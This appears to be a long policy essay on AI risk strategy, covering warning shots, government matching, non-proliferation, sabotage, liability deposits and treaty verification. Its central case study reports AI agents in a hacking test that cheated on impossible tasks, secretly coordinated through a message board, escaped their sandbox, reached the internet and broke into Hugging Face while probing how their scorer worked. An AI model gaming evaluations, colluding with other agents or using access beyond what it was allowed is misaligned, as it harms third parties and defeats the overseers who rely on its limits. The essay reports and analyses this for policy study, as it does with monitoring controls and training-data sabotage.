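One reader of a forum post about the paper also asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. Another objected that it overlooks the main safety measure many people want, a pause in AI development. The second objection is more useful, because premise 3 doesn't apply to a pause, which keeps the climber where she is instead of taking her higher as chalk does. Cappelen and colleagues would probably agree, since they list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies their argument might support.

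There is reason to hope that a malicious group's system fails early. If a cult's system works reliably for a year, the cult has time to give it more computers and more stolen passwords, so a failure at the end of that year could do much more harm than one in the first week. But an early failure protects the public only if somebody then stops the group. Aum Shinrikyo's early failures with biological weapons, for example, did not prevent its sarin attacks.

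### What should a government hope for from its own system?

A government that builds an AI system to match a malicious group's faces the same possible outcomes as the group, but the dangers differ. If the system does nothing useful, the government has wasted money and may have neglected better defences. If the system obeys but loses to a rival's, the public is exposed while officials believe it is protected. The dangers are more serious if the system disobeys or if it succeeds.

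In Bengio's example of disobedience, a military AI ordered to destroy an enemy's computer networks might decide that it needs more data and experience to do this well. It might then treat the enemy's people as obstacles and harm them in ways its commanders never intended, even if their purpose was lawful.

Success brings back the danger that a later government will misuse the system. Safety researchers want systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct them from outside, but this increases the risk because new officials can redirect them the same way.

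A system that refuses illegal orders would give more protection against a corrupt minister, but it might also refuse lawful orders if its designers had misunderstood the law or the law later changed. A government programme needs independent checks in any case, and these would ease the tension between these two risks if they covered every change to the system's goals.

At best, a government's system could help to stop a malicious or uncontrolled one. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that humanity might survive in a world of many superhuman AI systems because the aligned ones hold back the rest. But they say this might not work, because the systems may fight instead of bargaining, a misaligned system might be able to destroy humanity easily despite the others, and safeguards may leave aligned systems weaker than their rivals. A government that removed safeguards to strengthen its system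 would give up part of what made that system useful for protection.

The climber argument also applies to a matching system, because officials tend to trust a system that hasn't failed and give it more to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system connected to 10 networks has a 10% chance each year of damaging all of them, for an average of one damaged network a year. New safeguards cut the chance to 2%, so officials trust the system more and connect it to 100 networks. It now damages an average of two networks a year, which leaves the public worse off. If officials had kept it to 10 networks, the average would have fallen to 0.2.

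The argument therefore doesn't apply if a government limits its system's power regardless of the system's safety record, because safeguards that work then don't lead to a worse failure later. This limit is hard to maintain in a race, when every successful test becomes a reason to use the system more widely. But the government can also make its own system fail on purpose in an isolated laboratory, which it can't do with a cult's system. Engineers can then study the failure before anyone outside is at risk.

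### Hoping for a failure, permitting one and causing one

A person can hope that a dangerous system fails early while doing everything possible to prevent any failure, because the hope is only a judgement about which outcome would be less bad. Even if an early failure would be better than a late one, it doesn't follow that anyone may cause it, or permit it by choosing not to prevent it when they have the power and the duty to do so.

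Philosophers have debated this question in connection with accidents that might persuade the public to support a ban on advanced AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggested using accidents for this purpose. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a distant goal. The ban might never come, or might turn out to be unnecessary, but the people hurt in the accident would have suffered either way.

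They also have practical objections. Companies that profit from AI can describe a small accident as a glitch they have fixed, while a very large one may come too late for a ban to help. A useful accident may never happen, because a dangerous system might behave well until it is too powerful to stop. People who did nothing to prevent an accident will also struggle to convince anyone when they campaign on it afterwards.

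Sterri and Skjelbred don't rule out every strategy that relies on harm. They propose allowing rapid job losses from automation, in the hope that angry workers will demand a ban. They admit this is ethically dubious, but consider it more acceptable because societies already let firms replace workers with machines.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they proposed being ready to push for a ban after an accident, not causing one. They also deny that this amounts to allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense. They say people typically allow harm in this sense when they know they could have prevented it and others would ordinarily expect them to help.

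That defence works better for campaigners than for governments. A campaigner who drafts a law in case of an accident usually has no power to prevent the accident, but people expect a government to protect them. If police know a cult is about to launch an AI system and could stop the launch, waiting for the system to fail in public would be allowing the harm, even by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's definition.

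The climber example can also obscure the problem of consent. The climber chose to climb and only she falls, whereas the people killed by a failing AI system may have had no say in building it. An official who lets them die to prevent a larger disaster is using them for other people's benefit without their consent. The official would also be accepting near-certain deaths for a benefit that depends on several guesses: that the system will fail anyway, that a later failure will be worse, and that nobody will find a way to prevent it in the meantime.

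Making a malicious group's AI system fail can be justified, but it matters how it fails. Police who gain access to a cult's system could shut it down. They could also try to change its goals so that it works against the cult. If that went wrong, they would have turned a weapon with a known owner into a system that nobody controls.

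## Does a visible AI failure slow the race?

A *warning shot* is an AI failure that people can see and survive, and that could change how they judge the danger. Some people hope that such a failure would persuade governments and developers to slow down. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. The next five months give some evidence about whether that hope is realistic.

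A visible AI failure does harm itself, so it is worth having only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the failure does 10 units of harm and a later disaster would do 1,000. The failure then has to cut the chance of the disaster by more than one percentage point, because 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If it instead speeds up the race and raises that chance by one point, it adds 20 units of expected harm, 10 directly and 10 through the higher risk of disaster.

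Nobody can know beforehand how people will react to a failure. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it leads to reforms that cut the chance of disaster by five percentage points, a 20% chance that it speeds up the race and raises the chance of disaster by three points, and a 50% chance that it changes nothing. On average, the failure cuts the chance of disaster by 0.9 points. That benefit is worth 9, slightly less than the harm the failure does.

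### Why a warning might or might not work

The space programme is a hopeful precedent. In January 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable materials. Six of NASA's seven later attempts to land astronauts on the moon succeeded.

A failure can also change leaders' minds about a danger they knew only from theory. In the RAND model, a failure that convinced both governments that the shared cost of accelerating was high could move them from racing to restraint.

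*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the Apollo example to explain why AI is different. NASA understood every part of its rocket, but AI developers train their models instead of designing them piece by piece. When a model misbehaves, they usually retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

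People may also draw the wrong lesson, because a shock can help whoever has a plan ready, whether or not the plan addresses the cause. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they had to hurry to build better defences against pandemics. The supplement compares this with COVID-19. Even a small chance that the virus had escaped from a laboratory was a good reason to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but in August 2025 such research was continuing largely without restriction. Similarly, American officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government used the attacks of September 11, 2001, to justify it, although Iraq had little to do with them.

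A warning may also come too late. A superintelligent system trying to take over would avoid clumsy mistakes that let people stop it, so the failures people survive will probably come from weaker systems. Developers can then blame a failure on the system's weakness and propose a more capable model as the fix. And if each attempted escape is only slightly more competent than the last, people may get used to them. This objection is strong for superintelligence but weaker for hacking systems, where a survivable failure is direct evidence of what criminals could do with a similar model.

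Tan objects that a limited disaster can change what governments believe about the danger but not what they expect to gain by coming first. Participants in the laboratory race barely distinguished a large risk from a very large one, which is another reason to doubt that a visible failure would slow governments down. If leaders behave similarly, a warning will most affect those who thought the danger was small.

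### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without open access to the internet. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat.

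About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, worked with another, Redwood Research. Between July 8 and July 13, the agents sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

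The agents had already worked out how to produce the right answers. Their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained those answers, and that they were searching Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes several chances to stop the agents earlier.

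| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents using the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the hacking tests, but they let the tests continue |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
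| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| July 19 | An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They went from a single server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. But the harm was limited, as Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with its public models and data, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The incident was a loss of control rather than misuse, since Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly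 believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had kept testing despite about six weeks of smaller warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice and to act. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered. So a warning can go unheeded even when the people who see it work for the same company as the people who can stop the work.

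OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly provides the kind of diagnosis that NASA produced. The company found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had then rewarded it. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI's software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble hadn't been running on these tests, but the company believes it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

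Outsiders have checked only some of this. Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' work, largely with AI tools they called often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced their editing, though they stand by their conclusions. They didn't study the agents' later break-in at OpenAI. METR has since called for investigations of whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the planned fixes would work, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months.

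### When safeguards blocked the defenders

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. Its staff first sent the records to leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers. They finished in hours what would normally have taken days, without sending the stolen passwords in the records outside the company.

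According to Fortune (2026), the claim that safeguards had hindered the defence drew even more attention than the attack. Supporters of open release can use it to argue that defenders need models nobody can lock them out of, while supporters of restriction can use it to argue for special access for approved defenders. Hugging Face said that it wasn't arguing against safeguards, and advised companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Someone who favours matching might say that a government needs its own model for the same reason, though Hugging Face managed with a model that anyone could download.

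OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to press for a quick release of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*. Security experts told Axios that open-weight models would be able to carry out the same kind of hack within months. That gives governments a reason to act quickly, but it doesn't by itself justify matching malicious actors' AI capabilities.

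### How much did companies slow down?

OpenAI stopped all work with the research model that had led the attack on July 25. It then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding) on the models it planned to release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on August 18 that the company was moving resources to safety. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on August 26, and the company called the cost and delay to its research significant.

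In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

Anthropic announced its own delay on November 30. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone initial training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

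| Company | What it delayed | Length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for models it meant to release | Two weeks, according to the company's *Path to Astra* |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |

AISI's February estimate gives a rough idea of how much progress such delays hold back. If the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 7% in two weeks and 23% in six. A six-week pause would therefore have a noticeable effect if every leading developer joined it. If only one company paused, the others would continue, and the frontier would slow only to the extent that the company was ahead.

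OpenAI made a similar complaint. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company paused at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. This fits the objection that a warning does not reduce the reward for winning the race. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its stock-market listing while it worked on safety. But Anthropic went ahead in November with the biggest initial share offering in history.

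In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits its users set. Dropping the release went further than a pause, but it didn't stop OpenAI from selling related models. In early December the company agreed to give more developers and businesses access to its other Astra models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

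### What the appeals achieved

A week after OpenAI admitted its involvement, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. On September 12 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down, and Altman agreed.

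Neither the letter nor the essay bound anyone to slow down. Huamani and Chan named competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition as obstacles. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a regulator set safety rules. They cited the July attack as a reason.

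In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for legislation. He wanted the government to be able to stop the development of dangerous models, and he proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. That wait would slow development directly if Congress required it of everyone. But he still rejected a full pause, partly because of the main argument for staying ahead. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he said that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

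Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. InfoCom notes that they didn't explain how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

### What changed only procedure

OpenAI made its research easier to stop. In November it described Control Room, a central system that can halt any of its research models within 35 seconds of a decision. The models also stop if Control Room breaks down, although in November this safeguard covered only research on the most advanced models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that an automated monitor caught the September incident. By contrast, in July OpenAI took 11 days to notice what its agents were doing on the internet.

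Such controls could prevent a small failure from becoming a large one. As in the climber argument, they could also make executives more comfortable training stronger models, so they may not slow development.

The July attack also led others to look for similar failures. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real companies. AISI reported that in 10 of 122 runs of its own tests, models had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets. These disclosures gave officials better evidence that the problem wasn't confined to one company.

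On November 16 OpenAI agreed to admit four outside organisations, including METR, to assess its models. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to have six people working at OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreement but argued that it fell short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

The White House accord is also mainly about procedure, and a company could keep all its promises without delaying a model. In late September the heads of leading AI companies promised Trump that they would strengthen internal controls, work with outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the people running those controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that the companies are to hire auditors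 by the end of 2026 and that the committee should meet by January 31, 2027.

Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, also agreed in September that AI needed safety measures. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold regular talks. If an escaped system attacked a Chinese network, American officials could use the channel to explain that they hadn't ordered the attack, which might prevent retaliation. The channel doesn't limit what either country builds, but it could help create the trust that a limit would require.

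### When a warning becomes a reason to hurry

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force meant to keep America the world leader in AI, and put his intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, in charge. Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high" and that coming second would increase the dangers from America's adversaries. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports his remarks alongside growing concern about systems that had escaped their developers' control, beginning with the July attack.

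This is close to the reasoning in Tan's model. Clayton treated AI's danger as a reason to be first, so more evidence of danger could strengthen his case. The force is also supposed to study risks and had 120 days to report on them, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. It might still recommend more caution.

The Justice Department announced its own task force in November to coordinate prosecutions of foreign agents, criminal groups and companies that misuse AI, which is a form of countering. But according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department also set out in a memorandum to protect American leadership in AI and to recommend laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecution also does little about a failure like the one in July, in which no criminal was directing the AI.

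Trump wanted to stay ahead of China before the attack, and the attack didn't change his mind. In early December he still said that nobody could slow AI's development. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that shocks help people who already have plans. In this case, those people included both Trump, who wanted to go faster, and legislators who wanted a ban.

### Can the attack take credit for the slowdown?

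OpenAI's August pause is the strongest case for cause and effect, because the company itself linked it to the attack, though it also cited the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model. The September pause followed a separate incident. Anthropic said it had decided on its six-week delay independently of any security incidents, so the July attack may have had little influence on that decision.

The industry's appeals had other causes too. Executives called for a slowdown in September after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the threat to humanity. Sweeping Democratic victories in the November elections then made safety laws more likely, when voters were also worried about AI's effect on the economy. A YouGov poll in September found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, but a single poll can't show how many became concerned because of the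 attack.

We also can't know what would have happened without the attack. OpenAI might have trained its next models sooner, or discovered the same weaknesses in a worse incident a few months later. The attack probably delayed some of OpenAI's work by weeks and improved how the company monitors its models. But there is little evidence that it slowed the race as a whole, and none of the delays the companies announced was permanent.

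That may still be enough for the July failure to have done more good than harm, because it did so little harm. Suppose a later disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and the July attack did 0.1. The attack would then reduce expected harm overall if it cut the chance of disaster by more than a hundredth of a percentage point. OpenAI's new monitoring could plausibly achieve this, but an equally slight increase in the pressure to be first could cancel it.

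## What can a government do instead of matching?

A government that decides not to build a risky system can still act against the people who have one. It can repair what they would attack, keep the capability from reaching them, sabotage their projects, change what they stand to gain, or agree on limits with rivals able to keep an agreement. Repairs help against every kind of attacker. The other four work better on states and companies than on gangs, though governments can also join forces against criminals.

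### Give defenders a head start

While a leading developer has a hacking model and criminals don't, a government can help defenders use it first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The people who maintain important software need vetted access to the model and enough staff to write, test and install repairs. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said his department was working with the 11 largest banks to make sure they fixed their security flaws. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that regional and community banks would follow. The smallest banks, which probably have the fewest engineers, would therefore get help last.

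Once a software flaw is fixed, no one can exploit it, whether a gang, a foreign spy or an escaped AI agent. But fixing flaws doesn't stop an intruder who has a stolen password, and there is no equivalent fix for most pathogens.

Finding flaws faster may not make anyone safer. A flaw stops being dangerous only after people have found and confirmed it, then written, tested and installed a fix, and the slowest step limits how quickly flaws are fixed. As an invented example, suppose a country's software contains 1,000 flaws, and criminals will soon get a comparable model and find 200 of them at random. The table shows how many unfixed flaws the criminals will then know about.

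| Flaws defenders find | Flaws defenders fix | Unfixed flaws criminals know about | The same, if criminals also steal the defenders' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 180 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 180 | 900 |
| 500 | 200 | 160 | 400 |

Finding twice as many flaws doesn't hurt criminals unless defenders also fix more of them, and a longer list of unfixed flaws is more useful to anyone who steals it. Fixing twice as many leaves criminals worse off either way. But even a fix carries some risk, because attackers can study it and use what they learn against machines that haven't installed it.

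A longer list does help if somebody sorts it by severity. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 flaws would let an intruder take over a machine. Developers who know about all 1,000 can fix those 50 first, but those who know about only half will probably miss about 25. The clearinghouse in President Trump's June order was supposed to do this kind of sorting.

Critics of early access worry that it will also help attackers. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* says the White House turned to restrictions in June partly because unauthorised people had reportedly used restricted models. It argues that as many defenders as possible should have these tools, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way". That trade is reasonable for a web browser that updates itself within days, but not for a water plant that is slow to receive patches. The plant's operators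 would do better to disconnect its controls from the internet and practise running it by hand.

### Keep the capability out of the wrong hands

*Non-proliferation* means preventing a dangerous capability from spreading. For AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that governments track advanced chips and stop smugglers, that developers protect their models' parameters, and that companies check their customers and refuse harmful requests.

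Chip controls are feasible because few companies make the necessary machines and parts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. The United States already limits what China can buy. On November 16 it tightened limits on the chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

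These controls affect anyone who needs a lot of computing power, mostly states and companies. Customer checks and better security can also stop a criminal who needs an account or a stolen copy of a model. But none of these measures stops a gang that has already downloaded a capable model and can run it on a few chips.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks this gap will keep growing. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) distinguishes between two targets for policy. One is the frontier, meaning the most advanced models at any given time. These need huge computing centres, so governments can hope to control who builds them. The other is a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. Misuse depends on this second target, which may be extremely expensive to reach at first but gets cheaper every year.

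She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that the real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that inspectors can look for.

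Toner argues that societies should prepare for the spread instead. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier defined *adaptation* as reducing the harm expected when a given capability spreads to a given extent, and recommended it as a complement to limiting the spread. Toner calls the diffusion lag an "adaptation buffer" because it gives people time to prepare for what they know criminals will soon be able to do. Governments could use that time to train the operators of power and water systems, plan for recovery after a large cyberattack, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile masks and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, existing efforts of this kind are uneven and largely untested.

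Her argument is less convincing for capabilities that societies can't adapt to in time. An engineered pathogen might spread faster than doctors could produce a vaccine. Even a temporary delay is then valuable, if people use it to build defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that once a capability has spread there is a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and that a good defence will take ten years to build. If the capability spreads after two years, the public is exposed for eight, and the chance of an attack is about 15%. If controls hold it back until year five, the chance is under 10%. But if nobody ever builds the defence, the same delay lowers the chance of an attack over 30 years only from 43% to 40%.

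Toner accepts part of this reply. She supports delaying the release of new capabilities to lengthen the buffer, but objects to non-proliferation as a permanent solution. She also admits that adaptation could fail if several new dangers arrived within a few years, or if a new technique suddenly made criminals' existing models much better at hacking. And she doesn't extend the argument to loss of control, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

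If a government can't contain a capability or defend against it, its remaining option is to try to control something else the attacker needs. DNA screening, for example, happens at the companies that supply the DNA, so it can stop an attacker even if nobody knows about the attacker's AI model.

### Threaten or sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect powerful states to disable any AI project that could give one of them lasting dominance. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

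One argument is that countries have reason to stop another state's project to build a powerful AI system, because they would be in danger whether or not that state kept control of it. A system out of control would threaten everyone, and a state that kept control could use the system to impose its will on everyone else.

A government could begin by spying on the developers. It could then move to secret sabotage, such as tampering with a model's training data so that the model performs worse than expected. If it escalated further, it could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, and finally enter a wider conflict. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also think data centres would be hard to protect, because building a large one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary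 one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, so governments would need to say what they would attack and how far they would go. They should also put data centres far from cities and let outsiders inspect them, so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services. All of this requires good intelligence and the means to break into well-defended networks. An AI hacking system would be ideal for that work, so a government that chose this alternative might end up matching after all.

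Detection and escalation are the main problems with sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would lose 1,000 if its rival lost control of a system and 600 if the rival used it to dominate others. If there is a 30% chance of lost control and a 70% chance of domination, the expected loss is 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 600 = 720. Sabotage with an 80% chance of success would reduce that loss by 576. If a war would mean a loss of 5,000, sabotage is worthwhile only if the chance that it starts a war is below 11.5%. If there is also a 50% chance that the data centre is doing nothing dangerous, the limit falls to 5.8%.

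A government may find it hard to tell which side of such a limit it is on. Rendall and colleagues warn that, because cyberattacks can be secret, a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its own systems were already compromised, and both sides might then expect to win. Training runs can also go wrong without sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see this as useful cover for a saboteur, but engineers could also mistake an ordinary fault for an attack, and their government could retaliate. Tampering might also leave the rival with a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, which is one of the dangers the saboteur wanted to prevent.

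Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states can already do these things to each other, so it is better for them to understand the limits in advance. That is a good reason for rivals to discuss sabotage, but a weaker reason to rely on it. Sabotage is also of little use against dispersed criminal projects, which have no large data centre to attack and can replace any rented servers that police seize.

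### Make racing less profitable

Tan would reduce the pressure to race by changing what the players stand to gain and lose. In his model, the harm from a shared disaster cancels out, so it doesn't weaken the incentive to race, but a penalty on the leader alone would.

He proposes that a developer hand over a large deposit, *L*, before deploying an AGI. When the follower gets nothing, a player would rather lead than follow once the AGI is worth more than

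V = (I + (1 − π)L) / π

where *I* is the cost of deployment and *π* is the chance that the AGI is safe. In the earlier example, where deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 0.8 and a disaster costs each player 1,000, a deposit of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. A deposit of 2,000 raises it to 512.5, which is the level that suits both players. Tan's general result is that the deposit must be twice one player's loss. The leader's own loss has no effect on its choice, so the deposit has to represent the losses of both.

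Courts could not collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed them, so Tan would have the developer forfeit its deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. This is stricter than his formula, in which the leader pays only if the AGI is unsafe. If an uncertified developer were certain to lose its deposit, a deposit of 400 would be enough to raise the threshold to 512.5.

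Tan's other proposal is to share the prize, for example through a treaty that divides the profits from AGI. The share that the follower needs is

S = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

where *D* is each player's loss in a disaster. In the example this comes to about 49%, so the loser would have to receive almost as much as the winner. If a disaster cost each player only 100, a share of 40% would do.

Both proposals need someone to enforce them. A national regulator could require companies to pay a deposit before they released a model. But there is no authority above the United States and China to hold their deposits, and Tan concedes that the full amount would be more than any company or state could pay. A smaller deposit would still help, mainly against disasters that people survive. But a state that expected to gain total dominance might accept losing its deposit.

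Agreeing to share the prize has a similar weakness, because a state that had won such dominance could refuse to share. Rivals could reduce this danger by sharing before anyone wins, for instance by giving each other access to models or part ownership of a project. Sharing is easier when the technology is less decisive. If a country lets its allies use its flaw-finding system for repairs, they have less reason to build their own.

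Criminals won't apply for safety certificates or hand over deposits. The nearest equivalent is confiscating their profits after an arrest. But a legislature could make a company liable for some of the damage they cause if it rented out computing power without checking its customers, or lost a model's parameters through neglect. The risk of a large bill would give companies a reason to apply the controls that non-proliferation depends on.

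### Agree limits and check them

Rivals could also promise each other not to build certain systems, but they would first have to overcome a good deal of suspicion. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes how Chinese delegates at talks in Switzerland in 2024 treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned the conversation to American chip controls. So denying a rival the means to build AI can make it harder to reach an agreement with them. Later that year, though, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

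An agreement to limit AI development would need inspectors who could detect cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work into three tasks: preventing forbidden work on chips that are already monitored, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips. They expect inspectors to manage the first two. As a last resort, inspectors can cut the power to a monitored site or halt production at the few factories that make the chips.

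Hidden chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten measure sites in terms of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a large cooling plant, which a satellite can usually spot. A site with 1,000 can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 could escape notice if its owner works to hide it.

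Many chips are already hard to trace. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for much of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. That would be enough for a hundred hidden sites of 10,000 chips each.

Inspection will get harder as AI becomes more efficient. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10,000 chips today, and the number falls threefold each year. After about two years, a site with 1,000 chips would be enough, and after a little more than four years, the chips needed would fit in a shipping container. Toner's objection to non-proliferation therefore applies to treaties too. This is a reason to start early, because once every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search only for chips made before the agreement, and an earlier agreement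 leaves fewer of those.

Research needs even fewer chips than training does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out around half of the new methods behind two leading models. Scher calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier still need bigger, more visible clusters.

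Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research, many of which involve monitoring people instead of chips. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could interview researchers, or use an AI system that reads a company's code and reports only whether the code breaks the rules. Countries could also allow inspections at short notice, which members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have the right to demand, though none ever has.

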